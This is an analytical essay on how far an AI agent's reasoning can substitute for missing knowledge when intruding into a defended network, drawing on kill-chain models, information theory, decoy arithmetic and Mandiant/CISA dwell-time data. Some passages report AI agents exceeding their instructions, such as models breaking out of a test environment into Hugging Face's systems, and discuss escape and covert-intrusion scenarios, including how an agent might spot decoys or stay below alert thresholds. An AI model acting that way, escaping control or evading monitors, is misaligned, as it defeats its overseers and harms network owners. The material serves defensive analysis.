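# How far can an AI agent's intelligence make up for missing information when it attacks a defended network?

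## What does an intruder need to know about its target?

A network intrusion occurs when a person or program enters an organisation's computers without authorisation, usually to steal data, extort money or sabotage something. The people who run the network know which machines exist, what each one is for, who may log in where and what the security team records. Most intruders know little of this at first and have to find it out, often by interacting with systems that somebody may be watching. Here, "incomplete information" means that the intruder doesn't know facts that decide whether the attack succeeds, such as the network's layout, how it is monitored and which of its assets are fake.

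Some intruders are now AI agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop, choosing and carrying out their own next actions. Training teaches a model a great deal about computers in general but very little about the particular network it is attacking. How far its general skill can make up for that gap depends partly on what there is to know about the network.

### The course of an intrusion

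The best-known outline of an intrusion is the "kill chain" that three employees of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin described in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011). It has seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization (building the malicious payload), delivery, exploitation (setting the payload off), installation of a lasting presence, command and control (a channel to the intruder outside) and actions on objectives. They took the word "chain" from military targeting, where a failure at any one link stops the whole process.

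Most of that chain is about getting into the first machine. The final stage covers everything afterwards, which in a large network can be most of the work. Roy, Sharmin and colleagues (2021), in *Survey and Taxonomy of Adversarial Reconnaissance Techniques*, found that the model lacked detail on this later work and divided reconnaissance, the gathering of facts about a target, into an external phase before entry and an internal phase after it. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, makes a similar distinction in ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. The Reconnaissance category covers information that helps an intruder plan, while Discovery covers what an intruder learns about the system and the internal network once inside, which MITRE describes as getting its bearings before deciding how to act. Analysts now use these schemes for AI attackers too. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues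 (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, organised Google DeepMind's tests of attack skills around them, and Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, sorted real AI-enabled attacks by ATT&CK category.

Intruders usually start by researching an organisation from outside. They can learn a good deal about its structure, people and suppliers from company websites, news reports and staff profiles. These sources reveal much less about which software is out of date, which employees would report an odd message, or what sits behind the public-facing machines.

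Then the intruder needs a foothold, its first position inside the network. To get one, it must act on a guess, for example that a certain weakness is still there or that a stolen password still works. If the guess is right, the intruder may land on a machine it did not choose. It does not yet know what the machine is for, what its user is allowed to do, or what the security software on it has already reported.

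Once inside, an intruder tries to fill these gaps through discovery. Roy and colleagues sort the missing facts into those about the network, the individual machine, its applications and the users. They point out that these facts depend on one another, so an intruder may have to collect them in sequence. An account name, for example, is of little use until the intruder knows which machines accept it. A fast attacker therefore has less room to speed up discovery by looking for everything at once.

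To move from the first compromised machine to others, which security people call lateral movement, an intruder needs to know which credentials work where and which routes between machines are open. It also needs some idea of what would look strange on that network. A login at three in the morning may be routine at one company and alarming at another, and an intruder cannot learn which from textbooks on computer networks.

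To achieve its final goal, the intruder has to know where the valuable thing is, how to use it and whether it is genuine. Roy and colleagues describe the attack that cut power to customers in Ukraine for six hours on 23 December 2015. The attackers had studied the network from inside for six months and found, among other things, the devices that passed commands from the operator's control network to its substations. The same survey describes the group that stole $81 million from Bangladesh Bank. It spent two years on reconnaissance in some networks, learning the layout, the permissions, the monitoring software and the workings of SWIFT, the system through which banks send each other payment instructions. Roy and colleagues picked these cases to show how much reconnaissance can matter, so the cases are a poor guide to the typical intrusion. But in both, the attackers spent the time learning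 facts specific to the target that they had to observe directly, such as which devices a Ukrainian grid operator had installed and how one bank had connected its payment servers.

### Reconnaissance with and without traces

Gathering information can expose an intruder, and the risk depends on the method. *Adversarial Reconnaissance Mitigation and Modeling* (2023) gives the usual definitions. In active reconnaissance, the intruder sends something to the target and interprets the response. In passive reconnaissance, it only observes and draws conclusions, without interacting with the target. A company cannot see somebody reading its job advertisements on another firm's website, but if somebody probes its machines, they receive the traffic and can record it.

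The line between passive and active reconnaissance is less clear than the definitions suggest. A visit to the target's website leaves an entry in the target's records, and Hutchins and colleagues list web analytics as a way to detect reconnaissance. In practice, though, such a visit looks like a customer's. Inside a network, an intruder can listen to passing traffic without sending any, which counts as passive, but it must first take control of a machine there, which defenders can detect.

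Roy and colleagues judge external reconnaissance less likely to draw the defender's notice, and internal reconnaissance better at producing detail. The facts an intruder can gather safely therefore tend to be general. The facts that decide the later stages of an attack are mostly inside the network, where searching for them leaves traces. An intruder who wants to know how closely the defenders are watching may have to do something they could see.

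### What a well-defended network contains

Defenders can limit what an intruder learns about a network by restricting its access, since it cannot easily list resources outside its reach. Segmentation divides the network into zones with controlled crossings, so a foothold in one zone gives little view of the others. Least privilege gives each account only the rights its work requires, so a random stolen account probably gives access to little.

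Other measures make the intruder's behaviour visible. Endpoint protection is software on each machine that records behaviour and blocks or reports what looks hostile. Central logs collect the records of many machines in one place, so an analyst can compare them and copies survive if an intruder wipes the records on one machine. Active defenders are the people, or lately the AI systems, that watch the alerts and respond during an attack, and without them the other measures mostly just keep records.

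In a 2015 presentation, Lockheed Martin reported that its network had 145,000 managed desktops and 1.75 billion sensor events a day, or about 20,000 a second. Nearly all of those events presumably came from ordinary work. If a detector wrongly flagged only one harmless event in a million, it would still raise about 1,750 false alarms a day, and signs of a real intruder could be hidden among them.

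Decoys address this problem. A decoy is any fake asset that defenders plant to mislead or expose an intruder. A honeypot is a decoy machine or service, and a honeytoken is a decoy credential, file or record that raises an alert when somebody uses it. Decoys date back to at least 1986, when Clifford Stoll used planted bait to track a West German hacker who had got into the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explain that an alarm is stronger evidence of an intruder when innocent activity rarely sets it off. An administrator surveying a network can look very much like an intruder, so an alarm about surveying is weak evidence. Contact with a honeypot is a much stronger signal because a honeypot has no legitimate users. Hardly anyone except an intruder has a reason to touch it, so false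 alarms are close to zero.

A decoy detects only intruders that touch it, so Mittelsteadt and colleagues do not recommend honeypots as the sole means of detection. But decoys also give the intruder false information, which the other defences do not. Segmentation, for example, only withholds information. Once an intruder suspects that some of the passwords it finds are bait, it can trust each of them a little less.

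### The defender's dilemma and the intruder's dilemma

People who write about security often say that the attacker has the easier job, because the defender has to close every gap and the intruder needs only one. This problem, called the defender's dilemma, is serious for large networks. If one in ten thousand of Lockheed Martin's 145,000 desktops had a usable weakness, an intruder would have about fourteen ways in.

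*Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (Bejtlich, 2009), a short blog post by a security practitioner, describes a counterpart to the defender's dilemma. Once inside, the intruder has to avoid leaving any sign that the defenders detect, because a single one is enough for them to start a response. Bejtlich added that the chance of discovery rises as the intrusion spreads to more systems. In a simple model where each action independently has a chance *p* of giving the intruder away, the chance of completing *n* actions unnoticed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at one per cent, an intruder completes 100 actions unnoticed about 37 per cent of the time, and 300 actions about 5 per cent of the time.

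Real actions are not independent, which helps the intruder. Where the defenders have a blind spot, the intruder's three-hundredth action is as safe as the first. Bejtlich conceded something close to this when he said that detection depends on how much the security team can see, and that the team often does not control the machines it would need to see into. The two dilemmas are compatible in any case, because the defender's dilemma is about an intruder getting in and the intruder's dilemma is about staying in.

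In 2011, an intruder moved around Lockheed Martin's network using valid credentials, according to Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013). This was some months after a breach at RSA, the company behind the SecurID login system. The defenders first took the intruder for a new person in the department. "We almost missed it," said Steve Adegbite, Lockheed Martin's director of cybersecurity. The credentials got the intruder into the network and almost let them stay there undetected.

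Hutchins and colleagues went further than Bejtlich, concluding that such aggressors have "no inherent advantage over defenders". They argue that intruders reuse tools and infrastructure because building new ones is expensive, so a brilliant new exploit achieves nothing if the intruder then uses a control channel that the defenders already recognise. It is doubtful whether this applies to AI agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to write fresh code and vary their behaviour, to stay below the thresholds at which monitoring raises an alarm, and to blend in with the AI agents that organisations now use for IT work. In the model above, that would lower *p*. But to stay below a threshold, an agent has to know roughly where the threshold is, which is another fact it needs about the particular network.

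### Covert attacks by AI agents

A covert attack is an intrusion that succeeds only if the defenders do not notice it in time to stop it. A criminal who needs twenty minutes to encrypt a company's files can be noisy in the nineteenth, because the defenders then have almost no time to respond. A spy who wants to read the company's mail for a year has to stay unnoticed for that long. A faster attacker therefore needs less concealment for the same job.

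Covert attacks by AI agents come in two forms. In one, people direct the agent. They choose the target, and it does some or most of the work. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a group used Anthropic's Claude Code agent against about thirty organisations and automated 80 to 90 per cent of the operation. Anthropic believes the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. People who direct an agent can also give it information, including stolen or purchased data that it could not have worked out for itself.

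In the other form, the agent acts outside its instructions. In July 2026, for example, models trying to solve a test of their hacking skills broke out of OpenAI's test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. An agent that does this need not be hostile to the people in charge. "It's not gone rogue," the security researcher Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. Woodward thinks the agent did what it had been asked to do, but cheated. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, has also reported offensive behaviour from agents whose instructions did not call for it.

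An agent that outsiders direct starts out unfamiliar with the network. An agent that an organisation has deployed in its own network already has a foothold, working credentials and a good reason to be there, so it can skip the stages of an attack where an outsider knows least. Its weak point is its defined job. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing decoys outside the scope of that job, so that any contact with one shows that the agent has gone beyond it.

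This matters for catastrophic risk because many accounts of how AI could cause a disaster involve a capable system entering guarded computers unseen. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI development, a model could break into servers and run copies of itself there if it escaped. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that autonomous cyber weapons are a credible route to catastrophe. AI companies' safety rules reflect the same concern. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "High" if, among other things, the model can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. One way for a model to reach the next level, "Critical", is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal, which means it has to find out everything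 else for itself.

How much an intruder must find out depends on its goal. An escaped agent that only needs a server to run on can search many of them and take the worst defended, so it needs to know little about any one network. An agent that has to get into a particular laboratory, bank or power grid needs the facts about that network, where the defenders have had years to arrange what an intruder will find.

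## Which missing facts can reasoning supply, and which can it not?

An intruder can infer some facts about a network from general knowledge before any contact with it. It can learn others only through contact. It cannot guess facts that somebody picked at random, however long it thinks. How far intelligence can make up for missing information depends on which kinds of fact an attack needs, and defenders have some control over which kinds it needs.

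### Inference, contact and chance

Organisations usually build their networks from standard products, often leave the default settings in place, and employ administrators who learned from the same manuals and courses. An AI model was trained on much of that material, so it can form sensible expectations about a network it has never seen. If an organisation runs a program whose code is public, a capable enough model can also find flaws by reasoning about that code, without accessing the organisation's network. But general knowledge only gives probabilities. Most companies of a certain size may set up their accounts in a certain way, but that doesn't establish whether a particular company does.

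An agent can learn some facts only by examining the target. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) is about training software for penetration testing, in which security professionals simulate attacks to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. It notes that testers discover a network's layout bit by bit and do not know how a machine is set up until they examine it. An intruder also has to look to find out whether the administrators installed last week's update and whether anybody reads the alerts on a Sunday, because either answer would fit everything it knows about companies in general. Testers classify their jobs by how much of this information the client gives them in advance: all of it in a white-box test, part of it in a grey-box test and none in a black-box test.

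Reasoning can't supply facts that were chosen at random. A random 128-bit key is one of about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities. At a trillion guesses a second, an intruder would need about five billion billion years to try half of them, and no knowledge of the company would shorten the list. Similarly, a stolen password doesn't help an intruder work out its replacement unless the new password follows from the old.

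Defenders can change whether an attacker can work out a fact by reasoning. A password that an employee makes up is partly predictable, because people have habits, while one from a password manager is not. If an organisation gives the administrator account on every machine its own random password, an intruder can no longer guess one password that works on all of them. Staff can accidentally undo this protection by pasting the passwords into a shared document. The intruder then only has to find the document, and an agent can predict from general knowledge that people store passwords carelessly.

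### How much an observation can reveal

Information theory, the mathematics of communication and uncertainty, puts a limit on what reasoning can do with an observation. Let X be a fact about the network, Y everything the intruder has observed, and Z a conclusion that it works out from Y alone. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. One bit is enough to halve a list of equally likely possibilities. The data processing inequality is then

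I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Reasoning can extract information from observations but cannot add to it. Xie, in *Lecture 4* of a university course on information theory, writes that "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." Suppose X is the fact the intruder is missing, Y is what it has observed, and Z is what it computes from Y. Together, Y and Z carry I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) bits about X, where the second term is what Z adds for somebody who already knows Y. The same total can be written as I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). Because the intruder computed Z from Y, I(X;Z|Y) is zero, so I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). The last term cannot be negative, so Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does.

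For an AI agent, Y has to include its training data as well as what it has seen of the target. An informed intruder may learn a lot from a small clue, such as a product named in a job advertisement, because it already knows how companies usually install that product. The inequality allows this, but it rules out deriving information that is in neither the clue nor the training data, such as a random password somebody set this morning.

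The remaining uncertainty also sets a minimum rate of error. Suppose an intruder wants one database, which is equally likely to be on any of 1,024 machines. Finding it takes ten bits of information. If the intruder's observations supply four, six bits of uncertainty remain. By Fano's inequality, which Xie also proves, the chance of a wrong answer is at least the remaining uncertainty minus one, divided by the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities. Here that is (6 − 1)/10, or 50 per cent. The true figure can be much higher. If the observations have narrowed the search to 64 equally likely machines, the first guess will be wrong 63 times out of 64, however intelligent the intruder is.

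The beginner might not have got that far, though. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power who immediately sees everything the data imply, which no real observer can do. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned from the rules of its games and from playing against itself, with no human data, and became better than any human. By the classical measures it had learned almost nothing, because the rules and the training method can both be described briefly. The paper says this "is clearly missing the mark" and proposes a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

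This is a serious qualification for network security, because two agents can have the same records and public code, and one may see a flaw that the other misses. The records and code already implied the flaw, so the data processing inequality still holds, but in practice the better agent has learned something new. More intelligence brings an agent closer to the limit of what can be inferred from its observations, and nobody knows how far today's agents are from that limit.

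Some data contain a lot of information but almost no structure to learn. Finzi and colleagues give the example of a configuration file full of randomly generated keys. They also discuss pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short secret seed into a long string of digits. The seed determines every digit, so a thinker with unlimited computing could in principle work backwards to it. But cryptographers conjecture that no feasible computation can even tell the output of a good generator from true randomness. Much of the cryptography that protects networks depends on conjectures like this, and a clever enough mathematician could in principle overturn one. No such conjecture is needed to show that reasoning of any quality can't recover a key that came from a physically random source and left no trace in anything the intruder can see.

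### When looking is worth the risk

An intruder can learn some facts only by interacting with the network, so it has to decide which of them are worth looking for. Researchers call such problems partially observable because the agent has to act on signs of the world's true state, which it never sees directly. The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world. These probabilities make up its belief. Each action may change the state, produce an observation, or both, and the agent then updates its belief and chooses again.

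Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2013), in *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, applied this model to software that companies use to test their own networks. Earlier tools scanned everything first, then planned an attack as if the results were certain. The scanning took time, created a lot of traffic, and still left some uncertainty. In the POMDP version, scanning is an action like any other. The model penalizes each scan for both the time it takes and the risk of detection, so the software scans only when the result could affect what it does next.

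The software can also give up. In one example, success is worth 100 units and each action subtracts 10. When the chance of success is about 20 per cent, an attempt gains 20 − 10 = 10 units on average, so the software goes ahead. If a related attempt has already failed, the target machine probably has a protection that would stop both, and the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Another attempt would then lose 5 units on average, so the software stops. The example includes no penalty for detection. If the risk of detection subtracted another 10 units per action, even the attempt with a 20 per cent chance would only break even. Defenders can therefore deter a rational intruder without making an attack impossible.

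Decision theorists value a fact by how much it improves a decision. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *The Value of Information and Control*, a section of their AI textbook, give the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The best policy is worth 77 units with an ordinary forecast and 91 with perfect knowledge of the weather. Perfect knowledge therefore adds 14 units, which is the most that any better forecast could add. If the person would take the umbrella whatever the forecast, the information is worth nothing.

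Intelligence can replace some observation. An agent with good judgement skips observations that would not change its plan, so it leaves fewer traces than one that surveys everything. Some observations can also mislead, and a defender who plants a false password is trying to leave the intruder worse off for having looked. Poole and Mackworth say that the value of information is never negative, because an agent can always ignore what it learns, but that assumes the agent knows how far to trust what it sees.

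An agent can also choose observations that reveal more. Xie gives the puzzle of using a balance to find one counterfeit coin among twelve, when it may be either too light or too heavy. Comparing the coins two at a time may take six weighings. A clever scheme always finds the counterfeit in three, but no amount of intelligence can guarantee finding it in two. Each weighing has only three possible results (left side heavier, right side heavier, or level), so two weighings have nine combined results, which is too few to tell twelve coins apart.

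Counting the possibilities is harder in a network because there are so many. If each of 20 machines could be set up in ten ways, there are 10^20 possible networks. Sarraute and colleagues could not solve their model exactly at that scale, so they approximated by planning for single machines and combining the results. They also assumed that the software already knew the network's layout and firewall rules, which is reasonable for a company testing its own network but wrong for an outside attacker.

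*On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) argues that language models cope well with this sort of uncertainty without explicit calculation. A model keeps a written description of the target and can disregard parts that no longer hold, for instance after a failed attempt has locked an account. In older rule-based programs, somebody had to program each such correction. The argument is plausible, but a model can also disregard facts that are still true. The paper lists misleading responses and untested assumptions among the sources of uncertainty that testers face.

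An intruder's knowledge also goes out of date. In an example by Sarraute and colleagues, a tester knows that a machine lacks a certain protection, but after thirty days without further contact, the chance that somebody has switched it on is over 70 per cent. *POMDP + Information-Decay* (Schwartz, Kurniawati and El-Mahassni, 2020) adds a defender who sometimes changes the network during the attack. It represents the defender by a single number, the chance at each step that a given fact stops being true. If that chance is 1 per cent, half of what the intruder knew will have changed at least once after 69 steps. The intruder can look again, with the same drawbacks as before. A fast attacker has an advantage because fewer changes happen while it works.

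### The arithmetic of decoys

Decoys turn these ideas into numbers a defender can use. Suppose that a share *d* of the assets in a network are decoys and that an intruder cannot tell them from real ones. If it touches *m* assets, choosing each independently, the arithmetic is the same as for an intruder trying to complete a series of actions unnoticed. The chance that it meets at least one decoy is

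1 − (1 − *d*)^*m*.

If 5 per cent of a network's assets are decoys, an intruder that touches 10 assets has a 40 per cent chance of touching at least one decoy. The chance rises to about 50 per cent at 14 assets and 87 per cent at 40.

An intruder that reasons better can reduce *m* by working out which assets matter and leaving the rest alone. It can also recognise some decoys if the defenders made them carelessly. The table shows both effects, and the effect of doubling the number of decoys. The last row is for an intruder that recognises and avoids four decoys in five and never mistakes a real asset for a decoy.

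| | 10 touches | 40 touches |
|---|---|---|
| 5% decoys, none recognised | 40% | 87% |
| 10% decoys, none recognised | 65% | 99% |
| 5% decoys, four in five recognised | 10% | 34% |

An intruder that manages both reduces its risk from 87 to 10 per cent, a large benefit from intelligence. If its reasoning does neither, its risk is the same as a clumsy intruder's, even if it is far better at mathematics or programming, because those abilities are not in the formula.

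An intruder can recognise decoys only if they differ from real assets in some way it can observe. Schwartz and colleagues note that their software could learn to avoid honeypots as long as it had some chance of identifying them. If a decoy and a real asset look the same in every respect, the intruder's observations contain no information about which is which, and by the data processing inequality no amount of reasoning can produce any. Few decoys are that good, because the defender has to imitate the irregular traces that years of use leave on a real server. Whether the intruder recognises a decoy then depends on how well the defender imitates those traces and how well the intruder can detect the imitation.

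Suspicion can also make an intruder miss its target. If it is after a single asset and wrongly avoids a tenth of the real ones, there is a one in ten chance that its target is among those it avoids.

The formula is a simplification and can make the risk look too low or too high. An intruder that never touches the same asset twice does slightly worse than the formula predicts. In a network of 200 assets with ten decoys, it has a 90 per cent chance of meeting a decoy in 40 touches. Real intruders also go towards what looks valuable rather than choosing at random, and a sensible defender puts decoys there, so the share of decoys along an intruder's route may be well above the share in the whole network. But if somebody else has supplied the missing information by giving the intruder directions to its target, it may touch three assets and leave, and with 5 per cent decoys its risk is then only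 14 per cent.

### How much a superintelligence could infer

People who think about much more capable AI have argued for years over how far intelligence can go on little evidence. The best-known case that it can go far is Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In it, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern, at one bit per second. Humanity, whose average IQ in this world is 140, receives about four million bits over a month and a half and then spends ten years studying them. Further messages follow every ten years. People gradually work out that the bits form pictures of another universe, and what its physics is like. The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright, and they are running our universe as a simulation.

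Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used sensory data very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that inference has a limit, since one additional bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and an observer can learn nothing from a bit about a quantity with which it has no correlation. But he argues that this limit is far above anything humans do, and that people assume a limit must be modest just because it exists.

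In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal agrees that the first few frames of video would rule out a huge number of possible worlds, but argues that the returns then diminish quickly, because frame 21 mostly repeats what the first 20 showed. The frames also fit many theories. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that a light breeze swamps the effect, so webcam footage would suggest, if anything, that objects do not attract each other. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball and a specially built apparatus that kept out the wind to measure that attraction. Near the end, titotal reveals that the post's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made by programs with no law of gravity in them.

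Of the two arguments, Yudkowsky's better fits the standardised parts of a network. It depends on physics being simple enough for a short description to cover a lot of evidence. A network built from common products is partly simple in the same way, so a capable agent may infer from a few clues what a human tester would need days to establish. But the network also contains arbitrary choices that no simple rule generates, such as which machine got which job, who kept access after changing departments, and what the password is. Yudkowsky concedes that reasoning cannot recover a quantity that correlates with nothing the observer can see, and a random key is such a quantity.

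The story also includes a covert attack on a computer network. The humans persuade the aliens to give them Internet access, work out the network protocols and break in unnoticed. They think so much faster than the aliens that the whole process takes half a billion years for them and three days for the aliens. But they first spend a long time collecting information by studying the aliens' psychology and reading their physics papers. They are also lucky that the aliens are trying to be understood and suspect nothing. A defended network, by contrast, contains things planted to mislead intruders. titotal's fake apple resembles a honeypot in this respect, because even an observer who reasons perfectly from it will reach false conclusions about the world.

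Heninger and Johnson (2023) make a different objection in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts. No intelligence can predict a chaotic system for long, because small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather simulations, for example, become useless after about ten days. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten days of prediction. The average behaviour of a chaotic system is often still predictable, as climate is when weather is not. They think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable in principle.

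Computers are designed not to be chaotic, so in a network this argument applies mainly to the people. An intruder may be able to predict that about one employee in twenty will fall for a trick, without knowing which one. That is enough for getting in, which takes only one success. It is much less useful for staying hidden, because the intruder then needs to know whether the analyst on duty will take a particular alert seriously. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the essay replied that a capable system would choose plans that do not require predicting unpredictable things. That is a good answer when there are many plans to choose from, but segmentation and restricted accounts leave an intruder fewer, and some of those may depend on what one person does.

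Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes a position between these in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about the benefits of AI, mainly in medicine. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics and suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and what else limits it. An air force with too few planes, for example, gains nothing from hiring more pilots. His list of limits includes the speed of the outside world, the need for data and the inherent unpredictability of some systems. Particle physicists, for instance, have plenty of ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them. The AI researcher François Chollet put a related view in posts quoted by the blog Noahpinion, calling intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" (in the twelve-coin puzzle, the bound is three weighings).

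Amodei thinks a shortage of data holds intelligence back only for a while, because a capable AI would do more than analyse the data people give it. It would design and run its own experiments, choose them better and invent new ways to measure things, and so would get around many limits in time. AI agents that attack networks already have some of this freedom, since they can act on a network and observe what happens. The data processing inequality limits only what an agent can conclude from a fixed set of observations, so it is less of an obstacle to an agent that can collect more.

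A biologist can repeat a failed experiment on cells a hundred times and lose only time and money. An intruder that experiments on a watched network, however, gives the defenders evidence each time, and the network may change before the intruder has finished. Experimenting to make up for missing data, as Amodei suggests, therefore works best on a target that the agent can study at leisure, such as a copy of a commercial product running on its own machines. The agent cannot learn the target's own passwords, habits and decoys from a copy, because they exist only on the target, where an experiment can end the attack.

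## How long do human intruders go unnoticed?

Exploring a defended network is risky for an intruder only if somebody notices. The best evidence on how soon defenders notice comes from human intrusions, because companies that investigate break-ins have published figures on them since the early 2010s.

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reports every year on the targeted attacks it has investigated. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers 2025 and draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigation. The report's main measure is dwell time, the number of days an attacker is in a network before anybody detects the intrusion. The median in 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs under false or stolen identities to earn money for the regime.

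People carried out nearly all of these intrusions. Mandiant saw attackers use AI more, especially early in an attack, but does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

### Dwell time since 2011

Victims found the intrusion themselves in 52 per cent of the 2025 cases, compared with 43 per cent in 2024. An outsider, such as the police or a security company, told them in 34 per cent, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14 per cent, typically in a ransom note. The median dwell time was 9 days when the victim found the intrusion, 25 days when an outsider reported it (26 in one of Mandiant's charts) and 7 days when the attackers did.

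| Year | All cases (median days) | Found by the victim | Reported by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 |

In 2011, 94 per cent of victims learned of the intrusion from somebody else. The share of intrusions that went unnoticed for more than a year fell from 19 per cent in 2018 to 6 per cent in 2025.

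In the summary *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant vice president Kutscher (2026) writes that the recent rise in the median likely reflects growing sophistication, particularly in evading defences. The full report attributes it to the number of espionage and North Korean cases, which would raise the median even if no intruder had become better at hiding. The second explanation fits the numbers well. Espionage groups made up 16 per cent of the groups Mandiant encountered in 2025, twice their share in 2024, while the share of intrusions lasting more than six months fell slightly.

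### How fast criminals move

Criminals usually need much less than 14 days to move beyond the first machine. Breakout time is the time from the first foothold to the first move to another machine. CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, put the average for criminal groups at 29 minutes in 2025. It called this a 65 per cent increase in speed, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion data began to leave the network within four minutes of entry. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) described a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. According to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026), CrowdStrike's annual threat-hunting report now includes automated attacks, which earlier editions left out, so its totals can't be compared directly with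 those of past years.

Fourteen days is about 700 times as long as 29 minutes. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is a median for all kinds of intruder, the second is an average for criminals, and the two companies see different victims. But the gap is so wide that the typical criminal has probably moved beyond the first machine long before anybody notices.

Many criminal groups specialise, so that one breaks in and another takes over to steal data or deploy ransomware. Mandiant reports that the median time between the first access and this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a news article about the findings, the hand-off is often automatic, because the first group delivers the second group's malware directly. The second group may therefore have a foothold before any of its members has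 looked at the network, and it still has to find out what the network contains. In one case from 2025, the hand-off came about 70 minutes after the first infection, and the second group took another 45 minutes to start working by hand.

### What the median leaves out

Dwell time covers only intrusions that somebody eventually found, so better detection can raise the median by uncovering old intrusions. Suppose defenders have found nine intrusions, which lasted 2, 4, 6, 8, 11, 20, 40, 90 and 200 days. The median is 11 days. If better monitoring then reveals two more that have each lasted 400 days, the median rises to 20. Better detection may explain some of the rise in 2025, but we can't tell from the published figures.

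The starting date is also uncertain. Investigators count from the earliest evidence they have, and many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. If the logs of the intruder's first actions have been deleted, the intrusion may have begun before the date investigators report.

The median also mixes intruders who hide with intruders who announce themselves, such as ransomware gangs, which encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. In 44 per cent of Mandiant's ransomware cases in 2025, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers, after a median of five days. That figure depends mainly on how long the attackers took to prepare, and is little guide to how well anybody was looking for them. When the victim's staff discovered a ransomware intrusion themselves, the median was 12 days. If the gangs work faster next year, the overall median could fall without any improvement in defence.

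Excluding ransomware barely changes the share of intrusions discovered within a week in the 2025 data, which was 41.5 per cent for all investigations and 40.5 per cent without ransomware. Ransomware accounted for 13 per cent of the investigations and had a median dwell time of nine days. Attackers also gave themselves away in some of the other cases, for example by threatening to publish stolen data, but only in about a tenth of them.

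Attempts that defenders stopped at once are missing as well, since a company has little reason to hire investigators for a break-in that its filters blocked. The median of 14 days therefore covers only intrusions that somebody found and that were serious enough to investigate, so it doesn't measure how long an average attacker can expect to have.

The spread of the dwell times is more informative than the median, because it shows that the risk of discovery differs a great deal from one intrusion to another. If every intruder ran the same risk each day, a median of 14 days would put that risk at about 5 per cent, and about 29 per cent of intrusions would end in the first week. Six months is about 13 times 14 days, so only one intrusion in 2^13, or 8,192, would last longer than that. In Mandiant's data, 41.5 per cent ended in the first week and 11.6 per cent lasted longer than six months. Intruders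 who get through the first few weeks are mostly ones that the defenders were never likely to find, because of how they behave or where they are.

### Red teams that nobody noticed

Red-team exercises fill one gap in the dwell-time data, because a red team reports its intrusion whether or not the defenders saw it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs such exercises and publishes some of the results.

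In advisory AA23-059A, CISA (2023) describes testing a large critical-infrastructure organisation's security for three months in 2022, at the organisation's request. The testers sent tailored emails to seven employees, two of whom fell for them. The testers then spread across several sites, took over the server that manages logins, and reached workstations connected to the sensitive business systems they were targeting. CISA considered the organisation's security mature, but the defenders never detected the intrusion, even when the testers tried to provoke a response.

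The second exercise, called SILENTSHIELD, began in early 2023 at a large federal civilian agency, without notice to the defenders. It lasted about eight months, and the team worked openly with the agency's staff for three of them (CISA, 2024, advisory AA24-193A). ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* reported that nobody noticed the intrusion during the other five. The team got in through a web server with a known flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months. The team promptly reported the flaw to the few people at the agency who knew about the exercise. The agency then took more than two weeks to install the patch and did not investigate the affected servers thoroughly.

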